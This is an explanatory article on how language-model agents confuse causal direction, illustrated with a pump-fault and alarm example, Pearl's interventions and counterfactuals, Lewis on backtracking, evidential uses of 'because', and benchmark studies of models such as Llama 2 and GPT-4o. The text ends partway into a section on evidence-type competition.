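# When language-model agents reverse cause and effect: how it happens, how to test for it and how to review for it

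## What it means to reverse cause and effect, in explanations and in counterfactuals

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text plausibly. A language-model agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to run a command, open a file or search for a phrase. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the output to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. The trace is the record of the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. People now ask agents questions such as why a nightly job failed or why a patient got worse. The answers are causal claims, and somebody usually acts on them.

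*Because as a two-place operator*, a linguistics textbook page on LibreTexts, defines the causal claim CAUSE(p, q) as true exactly when p is true, q is true, and p's being true causes q to be true. The page adds that a truth table for this operator would look very much like the one for "and", because the causal part does not show up in it. Swapping p and q reverses the causal claim but still requires both p and q to be true. A checker who uses a log only to confirm that the alarm sounded and the pump failed will therefore pass both "the alarm sounded because the pump failed" and "the pump failed because the alarm sounded".

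Causal direction describes which of two causally linked things influences the other. X → Y means that X influences Y. A causal reversal means asserting or relying on Y → X when X → Y is true or is given in the text being read.

The definition includes "relying on" because an agent may never write that alarms cause faults and still give advice that makes sense only if they do. It includes "or the text" because some graders check answers against the world and others check them against a passage. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) built from 4,145 short passages, and defines a causal reversal as an answer option that inverts the direction established in the passage. By this standard, a correct claim about the world can count as a reversal. If a passage blames poor results on low morale when in fact the poor results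 lowered morale, a model that gives the true order has reversed the passage. A grader has to decide which standard applies before marking answers.

It also helps to distinguish general causal claims from particular ones, as the survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) does. "Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer" is a general claim about variables. "Smoking caused this patient's cancer" is a claim about one situation, and it can be false even though the general claim has cause and effect the right way round.

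### Three questions about causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie arranged three kinds of causal question as a "ladder of causation". In the version that Zhao and colleagues use for texts, the questions are what caused an outcome, what would happen if someone did a certain thing, and what would have happened if something had been different. Li and colleagues ask all three about a hospital report in which a clot has blocked a patient's coronary artery. They ask what caused the shortage of blood to the heart muscle, what outcome to expect if the doctors mechanically reopen the vessel, and whether less muscle would have died if someone had detected the blockage at the initial screening. The third kind of question is a counterfactual because it supposes something that did not happen.

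An agent can reverse cause and effect when answering any of the three questions. The reversal is easiest to miss in the last two, because the agent can answer them without naming a cause. The middle question also needs careful wording, because a question about an intervention doesn't always test direction. Zhao and colleagues say that "intervention" has a textual sense in their survey, which differs from the classical sense of manipulating the process that generates the data. Reopening an artery, for example, adds a new event to a story, and a model could predict the result from familiarity with heart treatment. The question tests direction when the action sets the state of something that already has its own causes, such as the alarm in the example below.

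### Errors that are easily taken for reversal

Suppose a pump fault at a plant sets off an alarm. An agent that reports that the alarm caused the fault has reversed cause and effect. An agent that reports that the fault kept the alarm quiet has made a sign error, because it has the direction right but puts "prevents" in place of "causes". The two errors lead to different bad advice. Someone who believes the reversal will try to change the pump by working on the alarm, while someone who believes the sign error will still go to the pump to change the alarm.

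A spurious link is a claimed causal link between two things when neither influences the other. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model asked what caused a car crash ignores the brake failure and picks the fact that the car was driving on Main Street, which the passage mentions but which had nothing to do with the crash. This kind of over-attribution seems to be common. Zhao and colleagues report that Gao and others tested the GPT series in 2023 and found the models asserting causal relations where none existed. Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that writers mark causal relations with phrases like "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely state that two events were unconnected, so a model trained on ordinary prose sees few examples of the absence of a cause. They also report that the Qwen models often decline to infer a cause, saying they have insufficient information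 when the passage contains enough. This is not a reversal of cause and effect, because the model claims no causal link.

Spurious causal links are most tempting when two things share a common cause. For example, a heat wave might strain the pump and also speed up the ventilation fans. Fan speed and pump trouble then rise and fall together, and an agent that has only the logs may conclude that the fans overloaded the pump. The reverse conclusion would also be wrong, because the pump trouble did not speed up the fans.

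Sometimes influence really does run both ways. An overloaded server answers late, the programs waiting for it send their requests again, and the repeated requests add to the load. An agent that names only one of these arrows has given half the story, but it has not reversed anything. Time usually pulls such a loop apart: the load at nine o'clock delays the replies a minute later, which raises the load a minute after that, and each of those arrows has a single direction. (The notation can mislead here. In the causal diagrams that von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work with, a double-headed arrow between two variables marks a shared background cause. It does not mean mutual influence.)

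What separates all these cases is what happens when somebody reaches in and changes one of the two things from outside.

| True relation | Change X from outside | Change Y from outside |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Y changes | X stays as it was |
| Y → X | Y stays as it was | X changes |
| X and Y share a common cause | Y stays as it was | X stays as it was |
| X and Y are unconnected | Y stays as it was | X stays as it was |
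| X and Y influence each other | Y changes | X changes |

The rows for a common cause and for no connection look alike. The two cases differ only in the logs, where variables with a common cause are correlated. An agent that makes a sign error expects the right variable to change, but expects it to rise when it would fall, or fall when it would rise.

### The fault and the alarm

Let a fault occur in 10% of shifts. The alarm sounds in 90% of the shifts with a fault and in 5% of the shifts without one. Over 1,000 shifts that comes to:

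| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

An engineer who notices that the alarm is silent can lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1.2%, because only 10 of the 865 silent shifts had a fault.

Now suppose that the manager disconnects the horn. The alarm is silent again, this time in every shift, but the pump has not changed. Faults still occur in 100 shifts out of 1,000, including the 90 in which the alarm would have sounded, so the chance of a fault is 10%.

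Pearl's notation distinguishes the two situations. P(fault | alarm silent) is the chance of a fault among the shifts in which someone observes a silent alarm. P(fault | do(alarm silent)) is the chance of a fault when someone makes the alarm silent. Following Pearl, von Kügelgen and colleagues define "do" using a causal model, which consists of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; and one equation for each explained variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and its own background conditions. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the arrows from causes to effects form no loops, this change can affect only X and the variables downstream of it. The alarm is downstream of the fault, so replacing the alarm's equation cannot change whether there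 is a fault.

Consider next an agent that has the arrow backwards and believes alarm → fault. Its beliefs fit the log perfectly. It holds that alarms sound in 13.5% of shifts, that a fault follows 66.7% of alarms, and that a fault follows 1.2% of silences. Multiply those out and all four cells of the table above come back exactly. As long as the log records only whether each thing occurred in a given shift, more of the same log will never expose the mistake. (Time stamps might, or a record of what happened when somebody worked on the horn.)

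The mistake affects the agent's predictions about actions. Because the agent treats the alarm as the cause of the faults, it predicts a fault rate of 1.2% when the horn is disconnected, the same as when the horn happens to be quiet. It therefore recommends silencing the alarms, which is sensible given its belief, since the measure is cheap and should remove nearly nine faults in ten. The same belief makes it undervalue repairing the pump, which is the real remedy. If the mechanics fix the pump so that faults stop, the alarm will sound in only 5% of shifts, but the agent expects the rate to stay at 13.5% because in its model the pump has no influence on the alarm. Agents that diagnose software failures can make the same error when they mistake a symptom for the cause.

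### Three steps to a counterfactual

A prediction about disconnecting the horn applies to shifts in general, while a counterfactual is about one particular shift that we already know something about. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the standard three steps for answering a counterfactual: infer the background conditions from what actually happened (abduction), change the fact in question (action), and recompute what follows (prediction).

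The model of the alarm has two equations and three background conditions, which we assume are independent of one another. The conditions are trouble (something is wrong inside the pump, 10% of shifts), sensor (the detector would respond to a fault, 90%) and stray (the horn would go off without a fault, 5%).

- fault := trouble
- alarm := sensor, if there is a fault; stray, if there is none

Last night the alarm sounded and the mechanics found a fault. Would there have been a fault if the alarm had been silent?

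1. Infer the background conditions. There was a fault, so trouble was present. The alarm sounded during a fault, so the sensor was working. Last night's events carry no information about stray, which stays at 5%.
2. Change the fact. Delete the alarm's equation and put alarm := silent in its place. The equation for the fault stays.
3. Recompute. The fault depends on trouble, and trouble was present, so the fault occurs. Nobody would have heard about it.

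Suppose instead that the alarm sounded and nobody has looked at the pump yet. Step one now gives a 66.7% probability that there was a fault, because 90 of 135 alarms come with one. Step two silences the alarm as before, and step three carries the 66.7% over unchanged. The probability of a fault when the alarm is silent therefore has three different values, depending on the question.

| Question | Arrow right (fault → alarm) | Arrow reversed (alarm → fault) |
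|---|---|---|
| The alarm is silent. How likely is a fault? | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Someone silences the alarm. How likely is a fault? | 10% | 1.2% |
| The alarm sounded. How likely would a fault have been, had someone silenced it? | 66.7% | 1.2% |

The agent with the reversed arrow gives the same answer to all three questions, and its error is largest on the counterfactual. An agent that answers 10% to the last question has failed at counterfactual reasoning but has not reversed cause and effect. It knows that silencing an alarm does not affect the pump, but it has skipped step one and ignored the evidence that the alarm sounded.

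Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a numerical example with the same result. X is a background quantity with average 0. Y is X plus some noise, and Z is X plus Y plus some noise. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, then asks about Y = 3. If they had seen only Y = 3, their best estimate of X would be 1.5, because a high Y is evidence of a high X. Setting Y to 3 leaves the average of X at 0. Supposing that Y had been 3 on this occasion leaves X at its observed value of 1 and raises Z from 2 to 3.

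*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) turns the procedure into a test for language models in a controlled, synthetic setting. The score measures how accurately a model predicts the changed outcome from the changed fact and the noise "inherited from the factual observation". This noise corresponds to trouble and sensor in the alarm case.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

The sentence "Had the alarm been silent, there would have been no fault" is false under the three steps, at least for last night, when the mechanics found a fault. Many people would still accept it, and someone who says it need not be confused. Philosophers have called this kind of sentence a backtracking counterfactual for nearly half a century.

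In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis borrows a story about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self and help. Lewis calls the second line of reasoning a back-tracking argument. It runs from a supposed present back to the past that would account for it, and then forward again.

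Lewis argues that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how to take them. If Caesar had been in command in Korea, we could say that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults. Either answer can be right in a suitable conversation, but not both together. Similarly, when someone offers a back-tracking argument, cooperative listeners shift to a reading on which the speaker could be right. On that reading, Lewis thinks it correct to say that if Jim had asked Jack for help, there would have been no quarrel. But when people are then asked whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, they go straight back to holding the quarrel fixed and say he loses nothing, since Jack would refuse anyway. On this ordinary reading, which Lewis calls the standard resolution, the past stays as it was but somehow doesn't have its usual effect, so Jim overcomes his pride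 and asks despite the quarrel.

One reason to prefer the ordinary reading is that people reason that way nearly all the time. When they work out what would follow if things were different now, they freely use what they know about the past but do not feel free to use what they know about the future. The other reason is that some counterfactual accounts of causation depend on it. Lewis held that a chain of counterfactual dependences joins a cause to its effect, and he required the ordinary reading for every link. Otherwise, effects would count as causes of their own causes. For example, "Had the alarm been silent, there would have been no fault" would be enough to make the alarm a cause of the fault. A footnote on the LibreTexts page mentions a similar account, that p caused q if q would not have happened without p, and this too works only on the ordinary reading.

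Lewis also sketches a procedure for the ordinary reading. It keeps the actual past up to shortly before the time in question, makes the supposed change with as little other difference as possible, and then lets events follow the laws of nature. He allows a brief transition period before the change, because things have to get from the actual past to the supposed present. For example, a match lying still a foot from the box cannot be alight in the same instant. In the alarm case, a grader should therefore not object if an agent imagines a wire working loose a minute earlier, as long as that does not affect the pump.

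Lewis was not content with the recipe because it assumes the difference between past and future instead of explaining it, cannot handle suppositions tied to no particular time ("if kangaroos had no tails"), and rules out time travel and other oddities that he thought should not be ruled out in advance. He therefore defended a more general analysis, which was supposed to imply that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Adam Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) that it fails to imply this in many ordinary cases involving thermodynamically irreversible processes. This is a serious objection to Lewis's explanation of the asymmetry, but a much weaker one to his description of how people ordinarily interpret counterfactuals, and a grader needs only the description. Replacing equations, as Pearl does, gives the same answer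 about the alarm without relying on Lewis's theory.

There are also good arguments for backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people switch between the two readings depending on context. They also quote the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that backtracking counterfactuals "are important in diagnostic reasoning" and have different truth conditions from the counterfactuals that bear on whether C causes E. Their formal version of backtracking keeps all the equations, instead of deleting one, and changes the background conditions as little as possible to make the supposed fact true.

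For the alarm, this version gives a less definite answer than the fluent sentence suggests. Last night the pump had a fault and the sensor worked. With both equations in place, the alarm could have been silent because there was no fault, or because the sensor was dead and missed it. Each alternative changes one background condition, so counting changes does not decide between them. Past frequencies would strongly favor "no fault", since 855 of the 865 silent shifts had none, which again puts the chance of a fault at 1.2%. The numerical example is ambiguous in the same way. If Y had been 3 with all the equations intact, Z might have been 3, 3.5 or 4, depending on whether the extra amount came from Y's noise, from X, or from some of each. A backtracking answer needs a rule about which background changes count as small, and agents seldom state one.

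Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which alternative situation is considered closest to the actual one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows this with a stock example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but only Suzy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters. On the usual account, Suzy's throw is the cause. But if the closest situation in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither of them does, then the bottle would have stayed whole had Billy not thrown, and the paper's definition makes his throw a cause of the shattering. The paper's framework can express causality with or without backtracking, depending on whether the definition includes an added condition.

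"Had the alarm been silent, there would have been no fault" can be a reasonable inference and a false causal claim. The inference is reasonable because a silent alarm usually means there is no fault, so an engineer who hears nothing all night is right to worry less. The causal claim is false because it implies that silencing the alarm would have prevented the fault. Both uses have the same wording, so a fluent sentence doesn't show which one the agent means. Lewis noticed that backtracking counterfactuals go naturally into the longer form "there would have to have been", which is a useful sign. "Had the alarm been silent, there would have to have been no fault" reads as a conclusion about the past, though a slightly overconfident one, since a dead sensor could also explain the silence. What the agent does next is a better sign. An agent that goes on to say that quiet nights need fewer inspections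 is using the alarm as evidence, while one that recommends removing the alarm to prevent faults has reversed cause and effect.

### When "because" gives a reason for believing

Explanations can lead to the same mistake, since "because" can introduce either a cause or a piece of evidence. An engineer might reasonably say "the alarm is sounding because there is a fault" or "there is a fault, because the alarm is sounding". In the second sentence, the alarm is the engineer's reason for believing there is a fault, but it did not cause the fault.

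The standard account of the difference comes from the linguist Eve Sweetser, who argues in *Conjunction, coordination, and subordination* (1990) that conjunctions work in three domains. In the content domain, "because" links events in the world. In the epistemic domain, it links a conclusion to the grounds for it. In the conversational domain, it gives the reason for saying something at all, as in "because you asked, the pump is fine". The linguist Werner Frey illustrates the first two with a German pair that translates directly. "Maria is very pale because she is ill" is a content use, and "Maria is ill because she is very pale" is an epistemic one. Illness causes the pallor in both sentences, and only the order of the clauses differs. An evidential "because" is one used in the epistemic way, to give a reason for believing something rather than its cause.

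Sweetser thinks it more plausible that some conjunctions have a single meaning applied differently depending on context than that they have several dictionary meanings. She calls this pragmatic ambiguity. If that is right for "because", the word alone doesn't show how it is being used, and a reader has to know something about pallor and illness, or about pumps and horns, to tell cause from effect. Speakers usually pause before an evidential "because", and writers often put a comma there or add "must" or "probably" to the main clause, but none of these signs is reliable in a hurried incident note.

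A model could easily turn a reason for believing something into its cause. A technician writes, "Pump 3 has a fault, because its alarm has been going since four," and an agent has to fill in a form with one box for the cause and one for the effect. Li and colleagues list "because" among the explicit cues by which a model should detect causal relations in a text. The rule of thumb that whatever follows "because" is the cause works well for content uses, where "because" introduces the cause of an event. Applied to the technician's sentence, the same rule puts the alarm in the cause box. The form has no box for "how we know", so a second agent that reads only the form can't tell that the alarm was evidence of the fault rather than its cause.

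Rewording a note can also turn evidence into a cause, even when no form is involved. The "because" in the technician's sentence can introduce evidence for the fault, but English does not allow that reading in "it is because its alarm has been going since four that Pump 3 has a fault" or "Pump 3 has a fault not because of its age but because its alarm has been going". Both mean that the alarm caused the fault. An agent that tidies up a note, or makes it more emphatic, may thus turn a true remark into a false causal claim while keeping every fact in it.

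Dropping a phrase about belief can also reverse cause and effect. According to the LibreTexts page, "I believed that you love me because I am gullible" has two readings, because gullibility could explain either the belief or the love. "The technician believed that the pump had failed because the alarm sounded" is ambiguous in the same way. The sensible reading is that the alarm explains the belief. If a summary cuts "the technician believed that", the rest reads most naturally as a claim that the alarm made the pump fail. Negation creates a related ambiguity. "The pump did not stop because the alarm sounded" can mean that the alarm caused the pump to keep running, or that the pump stopped for a reason other than the alarm.

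An evidential "because" gives a reason for believing something, and that reason may be an effect of the thing believed, a cause of it, or something that shares a cause with it. In "there is a fault, because the alarm is sounding", the alarm is an effect of the fault. In "the alarm will be sounding by now, because the pump has failed", the pump failure is both the reason for the belief and the cause of the alarm. "The pump is probably struggling, because the fans are at full speed" is a fair inference on a hot day, when heat affects both, although the fans do nothing to the pump. So a grader cannot find the correct causal direction by reversing every evidential "because", and should not mark one as an error in itself. An agent that writes the first example may understand the plant perfectly well, but if the reader will act on the sentence, "the alarm is evidence of a fault" is safer wording.

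## Why models take direction from the order of telling and from what they already know

"The fault set off the alarm" and "the alarm went off because of a fault" report the same thing, but the second sentence starts with the effect. Writers use both orders, though not equally often. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. Where the cause and effect appeared within about 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time.

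A model that learns to continue text like this gains a little by treating whatever comes first as the cause. It probably gains more by learning that smoking causes cancer and relying on that whenever the two words come up. Both shortcuts often give the right causal direction without using what the passage says about influence. The order shortcut fails when a text begins with the effect. The prior-knowledge shortcut, which relies on what the model learned in training rather than on what the text says, fails when the text describes an unusual case.

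### Sequence and causation in Llama 2

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model can infer causal relations it has never been told. To rule out prior knowledge, they invented 100 events with names like "event84" and drew a causal graph, a set of arrows from causes to effects, that joined some of them. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, which means they trained the existing model further, on 36,000 short texts about these events. In the experiments on time, the texts gave only the order of events, as in "event40 happened before event28". For each test pair, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to three claims: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. Random guessing would pick each claim 33.3% of the time.

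In the first experiment, all the fine-tuning sentences for a given model named the two events in the same order, either always the earlier event first or always the later one. The test pairs were ones for which X → Y held in the hidden graph. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), chose X → Y this often:

| Fine-tuning sentences | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
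|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two fine-tuning sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two test wordings. The results depended only on whether the test named the events in the same order as the training text. When the researchers replaced the causal test sentences with ones that give no direction, such as "X is related to Y", they got almost the same four numbers, so the model had learned which name comes first and nothing about time or causes. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters did the same. The 0% in the table shows how a model can reverse cause and effect. After reading that Y followed X, it favors sentences that begin with Y, including "Y causes X".

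Mixing in paraphrases that named the events in the other order weakened this habit, even at a share of 10%. But once the order of mention was mixed, the models began to take "X happened before Y" to mean that X caused Y. This error is called the post hoc fallacy, from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this". Llama 2 models of all three sizes made it more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the larger models made it more often than the smaller ones.

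The fallacy does not by itself reverse cause and effect. Causes come before their effects, so a model that orders two events correctly and treats the earlier one as the cause can invent a spurious link, but it cannot reverse a real one. If a backup starts at 2:00 and a server crashes at 2:05, an agent with this habit will conclude that the backup caused the crash, not that the crash started the backup. For 76.85% of pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly inferred from the time order that the later event did not cause the earlier one; guessing would give 50%. A reversal requires something else, such as a mistake about which event came first.

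Joshi and colleagues then tried to remove the fallacy with more fine-tuning. They added explicit statements about causes to the texts, some positive ("event10 can cause event12") and some negative ("event6 does not cause event8"). On pairs that no such statement covered, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". This shows that a model can learn not to treat every sequence as a cause, but it is less clear that the model learned to reason better. The time order of two events doesn't establish whether the first caused the second, and the test had no option for "the text doesn't say". All the test pairs were also causally linked in the hidden graph, so "no causal relation" was false for every one of them. Someone who copies the remedy should check that the model hasn't just swapped one default answer for another.

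In the same study, models also failed to learn causal direction from counterfactuals, which makes their reliance on sequence look worse. Some of the fine-tuning texts said, for example, that Y would not have happened without X, given that Y had no other causes, which does imply that X caused Y. After training on these texts, the 7-billion-parameter model picked the right causal direction for 28.70% of linked pairs, which is below chance, and the larger models did no better than chance.

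### Stories that start from the end

Llama 2 had to learn its facts in training, but an agent usually has the relevant text in its input. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this second situation in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*. They had a language model invent everyday events, linked the events into a causal chain, and had the model write one sentence for each link. Each sentence had to make clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause. The forward version of the story runs from the first cause to the last effect. The reverse version runs from the last link to the first, and each sentence also names the effect before the cause.

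One of their chains is art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser. The reverse story opens with the fundraiser, which "was made possible because of the successful wine tasting event", and then moves to the tasting, which "was organized as a result of the art exhibition". A person can easily tell that the exhibition came first.

The researchers produced about 2,500 such narratives, with chains of 4 to 20 events. To check that people could follow them, they had three graduate students who had not seen the graphs put the events of 150 randomly chosen narratives back into causal order, with two students reading each narrative. Over 98% of the individual reconstructions matched the original chain exactly. This shows that the narratives are clear, but not how people would have scored on the models' test, because ordering events is easier to do carefully than answering scattered yes-or-no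 questions.

Yamin and colleagues gave the models only the story and asked them questions of the form "Did A cause B?" Indirect causes counted. They compared five ways of getting an answer. The last column shows results for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Method | What happens | Result on reverse stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | The model reads the story and answers | Much worse than on forward stories |
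| Chain of thought | The model reasons step by step before answering | No significant gain |
| Worked examples | The model first sees sample stories with answers | No significant gain |
| Graph alone | The model writes out the causal chain, and ordinary software follows the arrows | As good as on forward stories |
| Story plus graph | The model gets its own chain back together with the story, and answers | The gain disappears |

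The first three methods all did very well on forward stories. Accuracy was much lower on reverse stories and fell further as the chains got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B also did much worse on the reverse stories. Surprisingly, the worked examples didn't help, even though one of them was a story told from the effect back to the cause (oxygen increased because plants grew, and plants grew because it rained), followed by the correct answer.

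Yamin and colleagues say that the models often treat the event told earlier as the cause. This explanation fits the pattern well, but accuracy figures alone can't establish it. A model that wrongly answers "no" when asked whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser may have reversed cause and effect, or it may treat the two events as causally unconnected. An evaluator can distinguish these errors by comparing the answers to "Did A cause B?" and "Did B cause A?" for the same pair, but the published figures don't break the errors down in this way.

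The researchers repeated the test with causal relations they had not made up, taken from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. They chose chains of 3 to 9 events, such as fatigue → accidents → injury, and told each chain in two ways. In the semi-synthetic stories, GPT-4o wrote the sentences. In the real-world stories, the sentences came from the web pages. The result held in both sets. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 model were less accurate on reverse stories, and the extracted graph brought GPT-4o's reverse results close to its forward ones.

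Some of the gap in these sets might come from clumsy writing. The published reverse story for bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger repeats a clause about the sting of rejection three times, which a forward story would not need to do. But clumsiness is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because the students reconstructed these chains nearly as well as the fully synthetic ones. Both readers were exactly right on 97.3% of the stories in each set.

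### The effect first within a sentence

A reverse story changes both the order of the sentences and the order inside each sentence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, studied order within individual causal statements. They collected statements from Wikipedia, news, and medical and scientific writing, and rewrote each one both with the cause first and with the effect first. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, on finding the causal relations. Some of the models did significantly worse when the effect came first, especially when the text used a phrase like "stem from" or "contribute to" instead of "because" or "due to".

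"Stem from" shows the direction of causation as clearly as "due to", wherever the cause stands in the sentence. If a model loses accuracy on one phrase and not the other, it has probably learned the direction of some expressions well and relies on the order of events in the text for the rest. This is only a guess, because Wu and colleagues give their results as a chart and a short description, and they also padded the texts with extra events. They scored whether models found a causal relation at all, so a drop in scores includes missed links as well as reversed ones.

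All six models also did worse as more words or events separated a cause from its effect. Many of their wrong picks were close in the text to the other half of the true pair. Wu and colleagues give the example of a report that describes heavy snow, then street cleaning, changed bus routes, careful pedestrians and finally a traffic jam. The snow caused the jam, but a model is likely to pick something from the middle of the report, such as the pedestrians, as the cause. A model can therefore mistake an event for a cause because it comes early in the text or because it is close to the effect.

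Wu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that language models cannot identify causes. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, while a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes, and they conclude that there is no theoretical basis for deriving a causal model from a language model. This argument seems too strong. Any probability distribution can be written as a product of predictions in any order, as they acknowledge when they introduce the word-by-word formula, so the formula doesn't limit what a model can represent. It does show that the training objective never requires the model to represent causal direction, which is a good reason to expect shortcuts. However, GPT-4o did identify the correct causal directions in stories told in reverse order, as long as it had to write out the whole causal chain.

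### Answering from an extracted graph

Consider what the graph method asks of a model in the fundraiser story.

1. Read the first sentence and write down tasting → fundraiser.
2. Read the second and write down exhibition → tasting.
3. Join the two at the event they share, which gives exhibition → tasting → fundraiser.
4. To answer "Did the exhibition cause the fundraiser?", let a program check whether the arrows lead from one to the other.

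Each sentence states its own causal link explicitly, so the first two steps are easy. The third is bookkeeping, and the fourth doesn't use a language model. The direct question is harder because no sentence mentions both the exhibition and the fundraiser. The model has to either find the two links and combine them in the reverse of the order in which they were told, or go by which event it read about first. With 20 events, the model may have many links to combine, which may be why accuracy fell with length.

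On reverse stories, Yamin and colleagues put the graph method about 50% ahead of the other methods. They also compared each model's direct answers with the graph that the same model had drawn from the same story, and on reverse stories the two often disagreed. (Whether the model in some sense "knew" the right answer is a separate matter, which other researchers study by probing its internal states.)

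Giving the model the story again along with the graph undid the improvement, even though the prompt explained that each item in the list was a cause of every item after it. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that drawing the graph forces a model to reason over the whole story, and that the model returns to the shortcut when the story is back in the prompt.

The conjecture is plausible, but the comparison changes two things. In the successful method, the model doesn't see the story again, and a program answers the question instead of the model. A model might make mistakes even when given a correct graph without the story. Having a model answer from the graph alone would separate the two explanations, but none of the five methods does this. Either explanation supports building a checker in which the model extracts the graph and software reads the answer from it, without asking the model to reconsider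 with the text in view.

This advice has limits. In the CauseNet tests, the extraction prompt listed the events and required a single chain containing all of them. The model therefore couldn't omit an event, draw a loop or declare two events unconnected, and only had to get the order right. An agent reading an incident log can't assume that the log describes a single chain.

Yamin and colleagues also tested stories in which one cause has several effects or several causes share an effect. In one, heavy rain causes a power outage and flooded streets, which both contribute to a traffic jam. Putting those four events in a single chain would mean claiming that the outage caused the flooding or the reverse, and neither is in the story. The models did only slightly worse on such stories than on simple chains, but in the CauseNet version, extracting a graph did not significantly improve their performance.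 The method corrects errors of order but helps much less with deciding which events are linked at all.

### When the usual cause is not the cause

The prior-knowledge shortcut is harder to object to, because much of language models' success at causal reasoning depends on it. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) says that most attempts to find causal relations with language models rely on what the models learned in training. It cites work by Kıcıman and others, who got very good results by giving a model the names of two variables and asking, for example, whether altitude causes temperature. The model can answer that without any measurements, but such methods stop working on sequences of events whose names mean nothing.

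Engineers also use prior knowledge. They know without studying a log that pump faults set off pump alarms. This becomes a problem when the text reports an exception. Yamin and colleagues wrote stories around such exceptions and always told causes before effects, so that relying on the order of telling would give the right answer and any errors would have to have another source.

In one story, a stressful job causes a character to lose sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful. GPT-4o was asked whether the job made her happier, and the correct answer was yes. The model was usually right when a story agreed with what it had learned in training, but did poorly on stories that contradicted it, like this one. As before, chain of thought and worked examples didn't solve the problem, but answering from the extracted graph did.

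Yamin and colleagues call these items "anti-causal", but most of them reverse the sign of an effect rather than its direction. The prompt that generated them asked for an event that causes the opposite of its normal effect, such as cancer leading to a longer life. Most people believe that stressful jobs make workers less happy, whereas the story says they make workers happier. In both cases, the job affects the happiness. A model that answers "no" is relying on its prior knowledge instead of the text, but its answer doesn't imply that happiness causes stressful jobs.

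The CauseNet version used a different kind of conflict. The researchers asked the model whether one event typically affects another and whether such an effect would be atypical. If it answered "no" and then "yes", the link counted as one that conflicts with its prior knowledge. About 5% of the relations did, among them a path from streambank erosion to higher prices. The researchers compared 100 stories that contained such links with 100 that didn't. GPT-4o's accuracy was as follows:

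| Story and link | Plain question | Chain of thought | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

On web sentences with a conflict, GPT-4o did little better than chance on a yes-or-no question. When it had to write out the chain, it put over 93% of the same pairs in the right order (last column), which is evidence against blaming badly written sentences for the errors on CauseNet's odd claims. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score on the conflicting links by five or six points but made no consistent difference for the smaller Llama model.

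These items don't show a reversal either. The model's prior belief was that there is normally no effect between erosion and prices, so its wrong answers deny a link. A direct test would need a text in which the usual cause and effect are swapped. Suppose a maintenance report says that the siren on a new alarm shook a fitting loose and so caused the pump to fail. Usually a fault sets off the alarm, but here the alarm caused the fault. An agent that relied on its prior knowledge would reverse cause and effect in this report. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested would probably make this mistake, since they set aside explicit causal statements in favor of their prior beliefs, but the results don't show how often it would happen.

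Model size doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to how well a model handles causal links that conflict with what it already knows. Yamin and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse because they have read more and so have stronger prior beliefs. They base this on the synthetic exceptions, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the Llama models. But their CauseNet results point slightly the other way. On conflicting links, Llama 3.1 8B got 61.4% with model-written sentences and 48.8% with web sentences, both below GPT-4o.

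### When the prompt overrides the training

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, gives a reason to doubt that training models on better causal evidence would be enough to stop prior knowledge from overriding the text. Xun trained models on mixtures of observations and the results of interventions, in artificial worlds where one kind of data shows a positive effect and the other a negative one. Real data can conflict in the same way. If a plant services its worst pumps most often, its log will show serviced pumps failing more, even though servicing prevents failures.

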